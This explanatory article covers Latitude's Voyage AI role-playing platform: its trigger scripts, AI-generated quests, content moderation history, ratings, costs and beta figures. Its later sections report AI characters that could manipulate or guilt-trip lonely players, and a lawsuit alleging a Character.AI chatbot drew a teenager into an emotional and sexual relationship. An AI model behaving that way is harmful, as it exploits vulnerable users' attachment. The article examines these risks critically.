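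Scripts, which are short JavaScript programs, fill some of the gaps. A script runs after a trigger's conditions are met and before its effects apply. It can add or cancel effects, record which places the party has visited, or accept either of two conditions where an ordinary trigger would need both. It can also rewrite triggers, including its own. All the scripts that run at the same stage of a turn share a time limit of half a second. If one uses up the time, the engine skips the rest but still applies their triggers' ordinary effects.

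This trigger changes Hollin Bay when the monster dies. It is untested but fits the wiki's schema:

```json
{
  "monster_dead": {
    "name": "monster_dead",
    "recurring": true,
    "conditions": [
      { "type": "story", "query": "The sea monster that haunts Hollin Bay has died" }
    ],
    "script": "triggers['monster_dead'].conditions = [{ type: 'party-location', operator: 'equals', value: 'Hollin Bay' }]",
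    "effects": [
      { "type": "story", "instruction": "The sea monster is dead. The boats of Hollin Bay fish at night again, and nobody rings the harbour bell to lure it away." }
    ]
  }
}
```

It works in three steps:

1. While the monster is alive, a model checks whether the recent story shows its death.
2. When the model decides that it does, the script replaces this condition with a check on where the party is.
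3. From the next turn on, code does the checking, and the narrator receives the instruction every turn that the party spends in the village.

The change depends on a single judgement by a model and lasts for the rest of the game, so a wrong judgement would affect everything after it. For example, if the harpoon only wounds the monster, but the narrator writes that the monster sinks and the water goes still, a model could mistake this for a death. The crews would then start fishing at night while the monster was still below them with 90 points of health.

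### Quests and encounters from the models

Models can also create quests during play. *Quests Reference* lists a task called `generateNewQuests` and a separate task that works out where a quest takes place. An author can influence the opening by writing a sentence or two in the `firstQuest` field. According to *Story Starts Reference*, a model then generates a matching quest at the start of the game.

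The engine can link the quests it generates into an arc, a longer plot with a recorded level of escalation. Each quest stores its position in the arc, and a quest marked "conclusive" ends the arc. These quests therefore have much the same structure as quests an author writes in advance.

Authors can steer the process with up to 5,000 characters of guidance. VoyageWiki's *Story Overview* recommends using it to define which situations deserve an arc, because the engine's choices are otherwise arbitrary. In its sample guidance, most quests come from a named person who needs something done, and take 3 to 10 turns. Arcs have 3 to 5 quests. They begin with visible damage, such as a burned farm, then reveal who is responsible and end in a confrontation. In Hollin Bay, a model following this guidance might start with cut mooring ropes and lead the player to a gang of wreckers with a hideout up the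 coast.

Accepting a quest set in a "nearby" or "distant" new location can fail with the message "Failed to accept quest". It is also unclear from the guides how a model-generated quest ends. Basic quests don't get an automatic completion trigger, so the author has to write one, but no author is present when a model generates a basic quest in the middle of a game. The engine presumably has some other way to complete these quests.

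Encounters are smaller situations that the player runs into, such as an empty boat drifting across the route to the lighthouse. A model builds them from the author's instructions and a list of elements in the world file. VoyageWiki's sample instructions call for "situations, not ambushes", with time for the player to look around before committing and at least one way out without fighting. They also specify that two of every five options should involve danger, which suggests that the model proposes several at a time. For recurring enemies, the wiki recommends writing a simple quest whose source is "Regional Danger", to give the model some context when it brings those enemies into the story.

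### Abilities, death and failure

Players care more about a goal if they can gain or lose something by pursuing it. They might gain a new ability, for example. A model checks the story's events for a reason to grant one, and on most turns finds none. VoyageWiki advises authors to define which kinds of ability exist and to require a teacher, an apprenticeship or a moment of revelation. In Hollin Bay, an old harpooner could teach the player to aim by the sound of the water.

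An author can't guarantee an ability as a reward, because no trigger effect grants one. But a trigger can add a trait, and the trait's skill bonuses apply at once. A "Monster Slayer" trait that adds 10 to harpooning would be a more dependable reward than a technique the model might not grant.

The author largely decides how death works. VoyageWiki's *Death Rules* describes a switch that makes death permanent and instructions, up to 4,000 characters long, for what the narrator should do when a character's health reaches zero. In the sample instructions, the character collapses, but an ally can still save them or enemies may take them prisoner. The character normally dies only if something else happens to them while they are down. The wiki presents this as better than instant death because it leads to scenes of captivity and escape. If the monster drags a player off the quay, the player could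 wake up on the rocks below the Skerry Light with a new problem to solve.

The wiki doesn't explain exactly when the engine applies these instructions, so an author can't be sure that every death will follow them. How dangerous a world feels also depends on how readily the narrator lets characters suffer.

Quests are more forgiving than fights because they can't be marked as failed. A quest can be hidden, available, accepted, completed, rejected, abandoned or expired, and only an offer can expire. If Tam drowns after the player has accepted his quest, it apparently stays in the journal until the player completes or abandons it. The quest record can't enforce deadlines either. If Tam wants the monster dead before the herring arrive, the author could write a trigger for turn 200 that has the narrator describe the herring passing and the crews leaving to find other work, but the journal would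 still list the quest as open.

### The void queen

Walton chose his own goal, to fight the void queen, in a day-long game he described on The NFX Podcast. The people he asked refused to help, and even the rebels he found preferred to disobey her quietly. So he left the empire to look for allies in the north, where he won over the raiders and their leader, Astrid. They planned to sneak in under the palace, blow up the queen's defences and attack her. The fight nearly killed them all. Walton's character survived with a few points of health, crawled over to save the unconscious Astrid, and afterwards held a funeral for a companion.

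Nobody in this account gives Walton a quest. He chose the enemy, looked for an army and made the plan, and each refusal gave him a new problem. The setting helped, since a game that opens with a tyrant hunting the player makes rebellion an obvious aim. Walton didn't mention whether a person or a model invented the queen, or whether the journal listed any of his goals as quests.

The plot is also familiar. Walton compared parts of it to *Dune*. So many stories have a fugitive gather allies and storm a palace that a language model can easily supply the next step. Keeping up the tension would be harder if the player had a less common goal, such as reforming the harbour's mooring fees.

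This single anecdote from the head of the company is good evidence that Voyage can produce such a story, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

### Is anything scripted?

The claim is best supported for dialogue. A model writes the characters' lines as the player talks to them, and neither VoyageWiki nor *Quests Reference* describes anything like a dialogue tree.

A Voyage author can plan a plot's ending in advance, although Latitude says Voyage has no pre-planned destiny. In one of VoyageWiki's sample quests, the player presents evidence against a corrupt council to a tribunal. The notes to the narrator describe this as "The primary ending", and the author has written earlier quests that can lead up to it. The player can still refuse to follow this path.

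Authors can build "invisible walls" in Voyage, although Latitude also complained in its release that players of traditional RPGs keep hitting them. One pattern in the wiki is a trigger that detects a forbidden action and has the narrator block it or steer the player elsewhere. Another kind can move the whole party to a different place, whatever the players typed.

Authors on Voyage don't have to script quests. They can let the models and players supply the goals, which a conventional RPG doesn't allow. Authors who want a particular mystery solved or a particular villain confronted will still need to script some of the story.

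### Freedom and endings

Some scripting is useful because an improvised story may gain complications for as long as the player keeps typing and never resolve any of them. Walton presents the lack of a fixed end as an advantage and promises content that "goes on forever". VoyageWiki's sample guidance warns against very long arcs because "players lose track and the AI loses the thread". In the void queen story, Walton supplied both the goal and the ending. The game offered him a new plot after his victory, but he stopped because he felt ready for a different story.

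A quest written by an author has an ending but may not be what the player wants to do. Designers were working on this problem long before language models. Skyrim (2011) uses templates for some of its quests, so the same request to clear out bandits can send players to different caves. *Story Manager*, a page on the fan-run reference site UESP, explains how the game can choose a quest in response to an event. The game works through a tree of conditions and normally starts a single quest. These quests always have a clear goal, but players soon recognise the template.

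Dwarf Fortress, first released in 2006, relies on simulation. It generates a world with centuries of history, then tracks the needs, injuries and grudges of the dwarves in the player's fortress. Its main mode has no final goal. Stories arise when these systems interact, for example when a flood drowns the only doctor, and players decide what the story was about. Each event has a cause in the simulation, whereas a narrator in Voyage can invent a cause.

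*Let CONAN tell you a story* (2018) describes a system that generates quests by planning. It starts with facts about characters, places and items, including what the characters want. A planner then searches for actions that lead from the present situation to the goal. For example, if Joan Kerr wants her father's logbook and it is in the lighthouse, the plan is to sail there, take it, return and hand it over. As long as the facts are right, a quest made this way can be completed. A language model may instead invent a quest for something that doesn't exist, which the engine then has to create.

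Newer systems try to combine a language model's freedom with a planned story. In Friends & Fables, world builders can divide a quest into steps, each with a location and instructions for the AI. According to Fables' *A World Builder's Guide on Quest Building*, the steps can branch in response to what players do. The world builder still has to think of the branches, but the AI improvises everything within them.

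In *Narrative Adherence in LLM driven Games*, Jørgensen and Tharmabalan, two students at Aalborg University, addressed what happens when a player leaves the planned story altogether. They built ChatRPG v3, a single-player game master made up of five AI agents. It follows a prewritten adventure and tracks the player's progress on a graph of the story. When the player strays, it tries to bring them back by means that make sense within the world, such as an NPC's influence. The students tested it by having people play, compare alternative versions of scenes and give feedback. The approach suits a player who has chosen a particular adventure, but it would have hindered Walton if the plan had been for him to join the rebels.

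Voyage's nearest equivalent is a trigger that repeats a hint every turn to lead the player to a quest. According to VoyageWiki, the hints should stop once the player discovers the quest, but the condition it recommends checks whether the player has completed it. If an author copied this condition, Tam could keep hinting about something in the water while the player was rowing out to kill it.

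## Content ratings, private worlds and younger players

A game that continues any story a player types will continue sexual and violent ones too. Latitude has faced this problem since AI Dungeon's first days, and its rules for Voyage grew largely out of a 2021 dispute with its players.

### The filter of April 2021

Some of AI Dungeon's players wanted sexual stories, but the game also produced them unprompted. Simonite reported that a player who tried to mount a dragon could find the story turning sexual, and that players posted examples of the game bringing children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional "safe mode" that filtered out certain words. Some players noticed that the filter improved the erotic writing because the model used more euphemisms.

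OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but it exempted Latitude. In April 2021, a new OpenAI monitoring system detected players whose prompts led the game to write sexual stories about children, and OpenAI demanded immediate action.

In Latitude's later account, *OpenAI and Filters*, the company instead learned that players were publishing such stories and approached OpenAI itself. OpenAI then let it choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex and ordinary fantasy violence. Latitude agreed with the ban on child sexual content, but it had no other supplier of language models and feared that OpenAI would shut the game down.

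Latitude switched on its own filter on 26 April without telling anyone. Utah Business reported that players began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and guessed at the reason. The next day Latitude said the filter targeted sexual or suggestive content about minors, including fantasy characters who look like minors. It promised players could still write about consenting adults and violence, and use profanity.

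The filter made obvious mistakes. It flagged the phrase "8-year-old laptop", presumably because it resembles a child's age. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a flagged story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and another in which the player was a mother and the game refused to mention her children. The filter also missed some content it should have caught.

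Even a much better filter would have raised many false alarms. AI Dungeon had more than 20,000 players a day, according to OpenAI's website. If each took 50 actions, and the filter wrongly flagged one harmless action in a thousand, it would have raised about 1,000 false alarms a day for Latitude, which had 20 employees.

### Who could read private stories

When the software flagged a private story, a Latitude developer could open it. The company told players on Discord that the reviewer would stop reading if the flag looked wrong, but might go on to read the player's other stories if it looked right. Walton told Vice that this happened in "very few cases", when a story broke the rules. Reviewers still had to read at least part of a wrongly flagged story to see that it was harmless.

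Two leaks in the same few weeks made players' fears worse, and people often confuse them. The earlier one came from a flaw in AI Dungeon's API, the interface through which an app requests data from the company's servers. Somebody using the name AetherDevSecOps found that the flaw gave access to unpublished stories. Latitude's *2021 API Vulnerability* dates the access to 15–19 April and says Latitude fixed the flaw promptly and found no sign that anyone else had used it. But Gizmodo Australia reported that AetherDevSecOps said they had found the same flaw once before, and went public because reporting it privately had not kept it fixed.

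The finder also analysed 188,000 of the downloaded adventures and found that about 31% contained words suggesting explicit sex. Counting words is a crude measure, but it shows that sexual stories were a large part of what people did with the game, and that Latitude was storing a lot of embarrassing material.

In the other leak, about 100 extracts from players' private stories appeared on the message board 4chan on 27 May. Latitude's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor at Taskup, a firm that worked for OpenAI's data-labelling supplier. The contractor labelled text to help OpenAI detect sexual content about children. Latitude says OpenAI had shared the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission. The contractor also claimed to have information that could identify a player, but nobody published it.

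### The players' revolt

Most players whom reporters quoted accepted that Latitude had to act against child sexual content. They objected to the errors and to strangers reading their stories. Some had used the game to explore things they couldn't discuss at home, and one told Vice that it had helped them deal with having been sexually abused as a child. That player compared the new policy to discovering "a hidden camera in the bedroom".

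AI Dungeon's rating on Google Play fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6 within weeks. The moderators of an unofficial Discord server shut it down temporarily so they could sleep. NovelAI, a new rival built on a model outside OpenAI's control, gained more than 6,000 members on its own server within days, before it had a product to test.

Players then found unsafe material in the stories that Latitude had used to train its version of the model. Latitude removed it and trained a new model, but then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model had also been trained on unsafe data. The game had therefore generated some of the offending passages unprompted. Rules about what users post were hard to apply when the model generated part of the text, and Latitude's software had banned people for passages they didn't write.

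Latitude stopped reading private stories in August 2021. According to Techdirt, the company also reached a compromise with OpenAI that month. If a player's text triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would now send the request to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player. Latitude later changed its main AI supplier.

On The NFX Podcast, Walton traced the trouble to copying social media companies, which flag what users post and ban those who break the rules. Players saw this as an invasion of privacy because they weren't posting anything. He now thinks the AI should have some limits, within which people should be able to play without worrying that someone will read their story. He said it took a couple of years to work this out and that the community is now "very happy" with the result, though he gave no figures.

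### Walls instead of bans

Latitude calls the new policy the Walls Approach. The company restricts what the AI may write and doesn't punish the player for what they type. Latitude's *How does content moderation work?* explains how this works in AI Dungeon:

1. A model writes several possible replies to the player's action.
2. A filter checks them for content that promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children.
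3. The player receives a reply that passes. If none does, the game shows a message and suggests ways to continue.

Nobody at Latitude reviews these cases, and the player gets no warning or ban. Latitude's *Does the team behind AI Dungeon read my unpublished content?* lists two exceptions to the general privacy rule: staff read a player's text if the player allows it for technical support or sends it in as feedback. The company encrypts stored stories but has to decrypt the parts it sends to a model. "Private" therefore means that people don't read the story, but software still processes it, and some of that software may belong to other companies. The privacy promise is also only company policy, and the company could be sold. When the genetic-testing firm 23andMe went bankrupt in March 2025, its customers' genetic data was among the assets for sale, and more than two dozen states sued to stop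 a sale without the customers' consent.

The August 2026 version of Latitude's *Voyage Community Guidelines* extends the policy to Voyage. The company doesn't moderate private and unlisted worlds "made for personal use", and blocks only content that suggests, promotes or glorifies the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude doesn't specify when personal use ends, and an author might share an unlisted world with two friends or with two thousand strangers.

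The filter has more to cover in Voyage than in AI Dungeon. Voyage's models write the narration, characters' hidden information, summaries and new places, and an image model draws portraits. If unsafe text got into an NPC's record, the engine could send it back to the narrator on later turns. Latitude hasn't said which of these outputs the filter checks.

### What authors can publish

Published worlds come under stricter rules. Authors have to rate their own worlds, and Latitude's moderators settle disputes.

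| Rating | Suitable for | Comparable film rating | Typical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All ages, including pre-teens | PG | Light tone, low stakes, simple themes |
| Teen | 13 and over | PG-13 | Real danger and suspense, with a clear moral framework |
| Mature | 17 and over | R | Dark themes, serious consequences, strong romantic tension |
| Unpublishable | Nobody | None | Includes all explicit sexual content |

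A world's rating depends on its overall tone and themes, so one grim event doesn't determine it. Hollin Bay, the invented fishing village, has drowned sailors and a monster, but it would probably be rated Teen if the author presented them as part of an adventure. It would be rated Mature if the story dwelt on the crews' despair and on what the monster did to the bodies. However, even a passing instance of content in the Unpublishable category keeps a world from being published.

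Under another rule, a world that mentions a higher rating or higher-rated content, even indirectly, automatically receives that rating, which is harder to reconcile with judging by tone. Latitude may be targeting authors who give a world a mild rating and then hint in its description that players will find higher-rated content there. Read literally, though, the rule could give a world a Mature rating because of one dark reference in a long lore entry.

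Mods also count toward a world's rating, so if Hollin Bay's author adds a Mature mod full of gruesome shipwrecks, the whole world becomes Mature. Comments can't exceed the rating of the world they appear under, and usernames and profile text can't go beyond Teen.

Software rates the cover images authors upload. It checks what the picture shows and scans any text in it for restricted words, then applies the stricter of the two results. A mild picture of the harbour could get a Mature rating because of one word in its title. Some subjects never raise an image above Teen, while others start at Teen and move up as the depiction becomes clearer or more graphic. The software also counts what a picture implies, so cropping or blurring an explicit image may not lower its rating.

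Latitude is stricter about published explicit content in Voyage than it was in AI Dungeon, where it created an Unrated category for such content. Voyage authors can include explicit sex only in private or unlisted worlds.

### The rating doesn't control the game

A child who opens an Everyone world may still get a story that is unsuitable for children. Latitude states in the same guidelines that ratings "do not limit what can happen" in a player's saved game. The rating covers what the author published, and the models write most of the story afterwards in response to the player. If a player of a cheerful version of Hollin Bay starts torturing prisoners, the world keeps its rating even though the story no longer fits it.

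Voyage's guidelines refer players to its AI safety settings without listing the levels. AI Dungeon has settings of the same name, and Latitude's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* lists their levels as Safe, Moderate and Mature. Safe prevents sexual, hateful, violent or triggering content, and Moderate limits some of it. Latitude has compared the three levels to the film ratings PG, PG-13 and R, and described Mature as its 18+ setting. Players can open a Mature scenario in Safe mode, but the AI then leaves out the mature content the scenario's author intended.

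A child's safety therefore depends less on the world's label than on the setting, who can change it, and whether a parent can lock it. At launch, *AI Dungeon maker Latitude unveils Voyage, a platform for creating AI-powered RPGs* described the platform as suitable for all ages, with some mature content that Walton compared to what people find on Steam, the large PC games shop. He said Voyage has safety measures and parental controls. Outlook Respawn's *Design Your Own World* (2026) repeated the assurance, but neither article explained what a parent can control. The community guidelines don't set a minimum age for players.

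App-store ratings are of limited help. An older App Store page for Latitude's *AI Dungeon* rated the game 12+, for infrequent or mild suggestive themes, profanity and fantasy violence. A customer reviewing the game on the same page warned that it had adult content, which was off by default. The rating fairly described the game on its default settings, but not everything it could write. Google tells parents that Play store ratings describe the maturity of an app's content, not whether the app was designed for a particular age group.

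In multiplayer games, one player's request shapes the story that everyone reads, a problem that neither ratings nor privacy can solve. In AI Dungeon, Latitude's promise never to moderate covers only single-player games, and its community rules cover how players treat one another. The list of what the Voyage guidelines apply to includes worlds, mods, images, comments, usernames and profiles, but not what people type during a shared game. Guests could find open games on Discord during the expanded beta, so a teenager might have joined a party of adult strangers. Latitude hasn't explained whose safety setting applies when players share a game.

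### Should private play be left alone?

The case for Latitude's approach relies heavily on what happened in 2021, when human review exposed innocent people's writing, automatic bans punished some of them for text the model had written, and extra copies of private text created more places it could leak from. A private story also has no audience to harm. Novelists write about murder and abuse without anybody checking their drafts, and players who expect someone to read their stories will avoid subjects that fiction handles well.

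Critics can answer that an AI game, unlike a novelist's notebook, generates material itself. Fortune found more than 500 scenarios involving the sexual exploitation of minors on Chub AI, a role-play site with few restrictions. Some of the experts it cited warned that such material could put real children in danger, while others thought it might be a less harmful outlet. Latitude blocks this category even in private games, but how well the block works is an open question. A company that never looks at private games can't easily count its filter's failures, so protecting players' privacy also makes it harder to tell whether the filter protects children.

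Latitude's description of the wall also doesn't cover a character who encourages a player to harm themselves, or one who makes a lonely player feel guilty for logging off. A safety setting might catch the encouragement of self-harm, but the guilt-tripping would be hard for any filter to detect because each line could look harmless by itself.

Latitude sells Voyage partly on players' attachment to its characters. The Google Play description, reproduced in AppGoblin's *Voyage*, promises that relationships evolve and that characters "feel like real people, not puppets". Walton came close to tears over a robot guard, which shows how strong the attachment can be. It may carry more risk than crying over a film character, which is generally considered harmless, because Voyage's characters can remember a player and can reply to one who says they have no other friends.

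### Character.AI

The closest precedent for these risks is Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. According to Hwb's *Character.AI*, a Welsh government guide for families, the characters can be fictional, based on real people or invented by the user. They remember recent chats, stay in character and can talk aloud.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had spent months talking to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship and that the company had failed to protect him. Other families brought similar cases. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

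A role-playing game differs from a companion app in ways that should reduce the risk. The player acts as somebody else, in a story with many characters and problems to solve. A narrator describes events from outside, which reminds the player that the story is fiction. A character like Ruth Pell can be busy, angry or dead, whereas a companion is always available and usually pleased to hear from the user. Character.AI also treated structure as safer. After it barred under-18s from open-ended chat in November 2025, it offered them Stories, interactive fiction in which the user chooses between options.

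Voyage's worlds are fictional, but players can type whatever they like, and a world's author can remove most of what distinguishes it from a companion chatbot. An author could create a private world with one cottage, no quests and one character who adores the player, and instruct the models that she never leaves or loses her temper. The author could also leave out the rules against flattery, which VoyageWiki recommends but which are optional. The result would essentially be a companion chatbot. Setzer's chatbot also came from a fantasy story, so a fictional setting doesn't guarantee much distance between player and character.

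### California's companion-chatbot law

California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Legislators made an exception for video games, but a narrow one. A bot in a game is exempt only if it

- limits its replies to the game,
- can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and
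- can't keep up a conversation on other topics unrelated to the game.

A shopkeeper with a fixed set of lines about swords easily qualifies for the exception, but Ruth Pell might not. Her brother died on the first boat the monster took, and if a player asks how she copes, a good narrator will have her talk about grief. That conversation is about the game, but it could also count as one about mental health, and the exception has no separate allowance for subjects that come up within the fiction. Voyage could safely rely on the exception only if Latitude blocked such subjects altogether, which would rule out a lot of ordinary drama.

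Voyage wouldn't be a companion chatbot just because it fell outside the exception. Latitude could argue that people come to it for adventure and that no single character exists to keep them company. But Latitude advertises characters who remember the player across sessions and feel like real people, which would weaken that argument because such characters are close to what the law describes.

If the law does apply, Latitude must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that they are talking to an AI, take reasonable steps against sexually explicit images, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It would not have to give these reminders to a twelve-year-old it believed to be an adult.

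## Prices, backers and the evidence from players

Voyage is free to start. In April Latitude also sold three subscriptions, which Outlook Respawn listed at $15, $30 and $50 a month. When the open beta began in August, Latitude made public servers free, reserved unlimited private servers for paying members, and let one membership cover both Voyage and AI Dungeon. Latitude charges by the month because every turn costs it money, as in AI Dungeon, so someone who plays for a year costs it far more than someone who quits after a weekend.

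### What a turn costs

AI companies charge by the token, and they charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads. Bicking (2025), the programmer who built Intra, compared prices in August 2025 while reviewing a rival game. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then cost $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written.

Latitude hasn't published what it pays or which model writes the story. ChatAI's *Latitude’s New AI Platform Turns Players Into Game Designers* reported in April that Voyage uses Gemini Flash for images. The figures below are therefore estimates for a hypothetical version of Voyage that runs entirely on Gemini 2.5 Flash at August 2025 prices.

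The estimate also requires the number of requests and the length of each. Most of the fifteen tasks listed on VoyageWiki run only when the story requires them. For example, the task for resolving actions runs for fights, spells and skill checks. An author's instructions for one task can take up about 5,000 tokens and the world background another 1,250, before the engine adds any lore, records or recent story. For comparison, *AI Dungeon Alternative* (Shailleen, 2026) cites AI Dungeon's help centre for limits of 2,000 tokens for free players and 32,000 on the most expensive plan.

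| Assumption | Light turn | Middle turn | Heavy turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A stroll along the quay | One throw of the harpoon | A fight with several NPCs |
| Model requests | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Tokens read | 8,000 | 32,000 | 104,000 |
| Tokens written | 350 | 1,150 | 3,300 |
| Estimated cost | 0.33 cents | 1.25 cents | 3.9 cents |

In the middle turn, the narrator reads 12,000 tokens and writes 400, or about 300 words. Five smaller requests each read 4,000 tokens and write 150. The sum is:

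```text
32,000 × $0.30 / 1,000,000  =  $0.0096
 1,150 × $2.50 / 1,000,000  =  $0.0029
                       total   $0.0125
```

Reading accounts for about three quarters of this cost, although each token written costs eight times as much as each token read. Memory is therefore expensive, because the engine has to send it again every turn. Bicking listed a Llama 3 model, one of Meta's downloadable models, at $0.59 per million tokens read and $0.79 per million written, and thought Gemini might cost slightly more. But because this turn is mostly reading, the Llama model would cost more, at 2 cents.

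The player sees only about a third of what the models write in the middle turn. The rest goes into checks and records. This is consistent with Bicking's argument that a developer is "doing it wrong" if the models don't produce more text than the player reads.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The cost would be lower if Latitude used a smaller model for simple tasks or received the discount that many AI companies give on text a customer sends repeatedly. Pictures, new regions and models that reason at length before answering would raise it. Prices have also changed since August 2025. When the makers of Friends & Fables opened the beta of their new game Craft in August 2026, they gave everyone unlimited use of one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, for ten days (Friends & Fables, 2026). They may have lost money on the promotion, but the unlimited offer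 suggests that the model was probably not expensive to run.

*Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games*, which Gwern wrote in the days of GPT-3, proposes a way to avoid most of this cost. Players would share a growing tree of stored passages and choices, and the model would write only when somebody wanted a new branch. Most play would cost almost nothing, because storage is much cheaper than running a model. This would suit Voyage badly, because two players who reach the same harbour with different wounds, enemies and equipment need different passages.

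### What the subscriptions buy

If Latitude spent the whole of a subscription on models, it could afford this many turns a month:

| Monthly price | All light turns | All middle turns | All heavy turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 4,600 | 1,200 | 380 |
| $30 | 9,200 | 2,400 | 760 |
| $50 | 15,300 | 4,000 | 1,270 |

On the middle assumptions, the cheapest plan covers about 40 turns a day, which is plenty for someone who plays for half an hour in the evening. But if Walton took one turn a minute on the Saturday he spent fighting the void queen, his thirteen hours would have cost Latitude almost $10. Latitude also has to pay for staff, app-store fees and free players' turns, so it needs many subscribers who play much less than their plans cover.

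Free public servers cost less to run than they appear to if people play together on them. When four players act on the same turn, the models have to interpret four actions but write only one scene. If each extra player adds two small requests to the middle turn, the cost per person falls from 1.25 cents to about 0.55 cents.

Latitude has tried a one-off price before. It explains in *Playing AI Dungeon* that it once sold a $10 upgrade called Traveler, which gave players on Steam faster responses and a larger context. It stopped selling the upgrade in September 2023 but still honours it, so someone who paid $10 years ago can still cost the company money. Latitude also wrote there that it had cut its AI costs again, so it could give free players more context.

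AI Dungeon's entry price may have risen. Latitude's *Membership Plan Overview* listed four paid tiers starting at $9.99 a month in October 2025, while DreamGen, a rival that reviews its competitors, listed a starting price of $14.99 in June 2026. The reviewer may have missed a cheaper tier. But $14.99 is close to Voyage's lowest price, so Latitude may have been aligning the two products' prices before it merged their memberships. Walton had agreed with his host on The NFX Podcast that the aim was to keep adding value without raising the fee.

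In the same interview, Currier said Latitude had been profitable "for like two and a half years", and Walton answered "Yeah". Counting back from early 2026, that would put the first profits in the second half of 2023, around the time Traveler ended. Latitude is private and doesn't have to publish accounts that would confirm this. The profits would have come from AI Dungeon, since Voyage had not launched. They show that people will pay for AI text adventures, but Voyage probably makes more requests per turn and may have thinner margins.

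### Who has invested

Latitude named its investors in the April release without saying how much each had put in:

| Investor | Other connection to AI or games |
|---|---|
| NFX | Its partner James Currier interviewed Walton |
| Griffin Gaming Partners | Invests in games companies |
| Album VC | None given |
| Midjourney | Makes an AI image generator |
| Google's AI Futures Fund | Google supplies some of Voyage's models |
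| Executives from Roblox | Roblox is a platform for games that players make |

The only executive Latitude named is Craig Donato, Roblox's former chief business officer, who now sits on Latitude's board. Roblox isn't on the list. Donato's experience is relevant because Voyage, like Roblox, needs players to supply the worlds. If Voyage grows, Google can gain both from its shares in Latitude and from selling access to its models. An investor may also offer a discount to companies it backs, and if so, Latitude pays less than the public prices used above.

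Currier has the most visible interest. NFX invested in August 2020, as he disclosed in the first minute of the podcast. He then called Latitude the leader in AI games, and he and Walton were about to host an AI gaming summit together. In the April release he described Voyage as "the first platform built around this truth", meaning that players want to be authors. He didn't press Walton on the product's weak points during the podcast, which is also the source of the void queen story, the claim about profits and the account of how the privacy dispute ended well.

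### The figures from the early beta

In April, Latitude released three numbers about the people who already had access to Voyage. All three lack the context needed to interpret them, though each seems large or suggests enthusiasm.

ChatAI reported that early users had interacted with more than 160,000 AI-generated characters. Without the number of users, that could mean 1,000 people meeting 160 characters each or 16,000 meeting ten. Models invent characters as players need them, so the total rises with any kind of play, but it doesn't measure how many characters were worth meeting again.

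The average player had made close to 3,000 decisions. If a decision is a turn and a turn takes a minute, that is 50 hours of play, which would be impressive for a game in testing and would have cost Latitude about $37 per player on the middle estimate. But a few obsessive players could have raised the average. If 90 of 100 players made 500 decisions each and the other ten made 25,500 each, the average would be 3,000 and the median 500. Latitude didn't specify what period the average covered or whether it included people who tried the game once and left.

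The two numbers give a rough idea of the beta's size. If players met a new character every 50 decisions, each would have met about 60, and 160,000 characters would mean about 2,700 players. The estimate falls to about 1,100 players with a new character every 20 decisions and rises to about 5,300 with one every 100. All three estimates are small compared with the audience of AI Dungeon, which had over a million registered players by early 2020, according to Outlook Respawn.

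The weakest of the three is Latitude's statement that nearly 60% of early users "are calling Voyage revolutionary". Latitude gave neither the question nor the number of people who answered it. The question matters because ticking "revolutionary" in a list shows less enthusiasm than writing it unprompted. Even with a random sample, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points for 20 people, compared with 3 for 1,000. This sample wasn't random, because getting into the early beta took some effort.

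Better measures would be the share of new players who still play a month later and the share who pay. Comparing them with the same figures for AI Dungeon would help most, because that would show whether the rules and records make people stay. Latitude should also have good data on what annoys its players. Walton told Currier that players can submit feedback along with the state of their game, and that an AI can read a thousand reports in two minutes and pick out the ten biggest problems.

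### Ratings and player reports

Voyage's Google Play page had no ratings when AppGoblin copied it in late April. New players still needed an invitation then, so the lack of ratings is not evidence of how the game has fared since August.

Reviews of AI game masters call for some suspicion. *Best AI Dungeon Masters for Solo Tabletop RPG Nights* (2026), an outside contribution to Game Industry News, warns that search results are full of sellers who rank their own tools first. DreamGen's review of AI Dungeon comes from a competitor, as does Shailleen's article of December 2026, which promotes the game Echo of Dreams. The article describes swords that vanish, an innkeeper who forgets his grudge and a player who spends the evening rewriting notes for the AI ("You're the game's bookkeeper"). Any AI Dungeon player would recognise the problem, but Shailleen is selling a game to people who have it.

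Complaints from Friends & Fables customers are more useful, because that game also keeps records of characters, places and fights. In *Platform Instability and Reliability Issues Make Long-Term Campaign Play Impossible*, posted by March 2026, one player reported that locations got scrambled, combats restarted wrongly and scenes retried endlessly on desktop, tablet and phone. The player said every campaign eventually needed manual repair or had to be abandoned, and concluded that the game didn't justify a subscription and felt like a prototype that customers were paying to test.

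In *feedback from a random online user*, another player gave the same game five stars for its world building, which helped the AI keep track of where NPCs were, and for characters that carry over from one campaign to the next. The player's one complaint was that credits "run out fast if you're having fun".

Two posts are too few to show how common either experience is, and neither is about Voyage, but they point to risks in its design. To players promised a reliable world, a scrambled location feels like a broken product, though it could pass for a joke in AI Dungeon's early days. And because every turn costs money, the players who enjoy the game most are the most likely to reach a limit or cost the company more than they pay.

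### Was Voyage the first?

Latitude called Voyage "the world's first AI role-playing game (RPG) platform", and GamesBeat repeated the claim. Several products came earlier:

| Product | Available by | What it had in common with Voyage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dungeon | 2019 | Unscripted stories from typed actions |
| The first Voyage | December 2021, in closed beta | Several AI games on one platform |
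| Hidden Door | August 2025 | Generated stories with characters, places and objectives |
| Friends & Fables | October 2025 | Player-made worlds, NPC memory and tabletop-style play |
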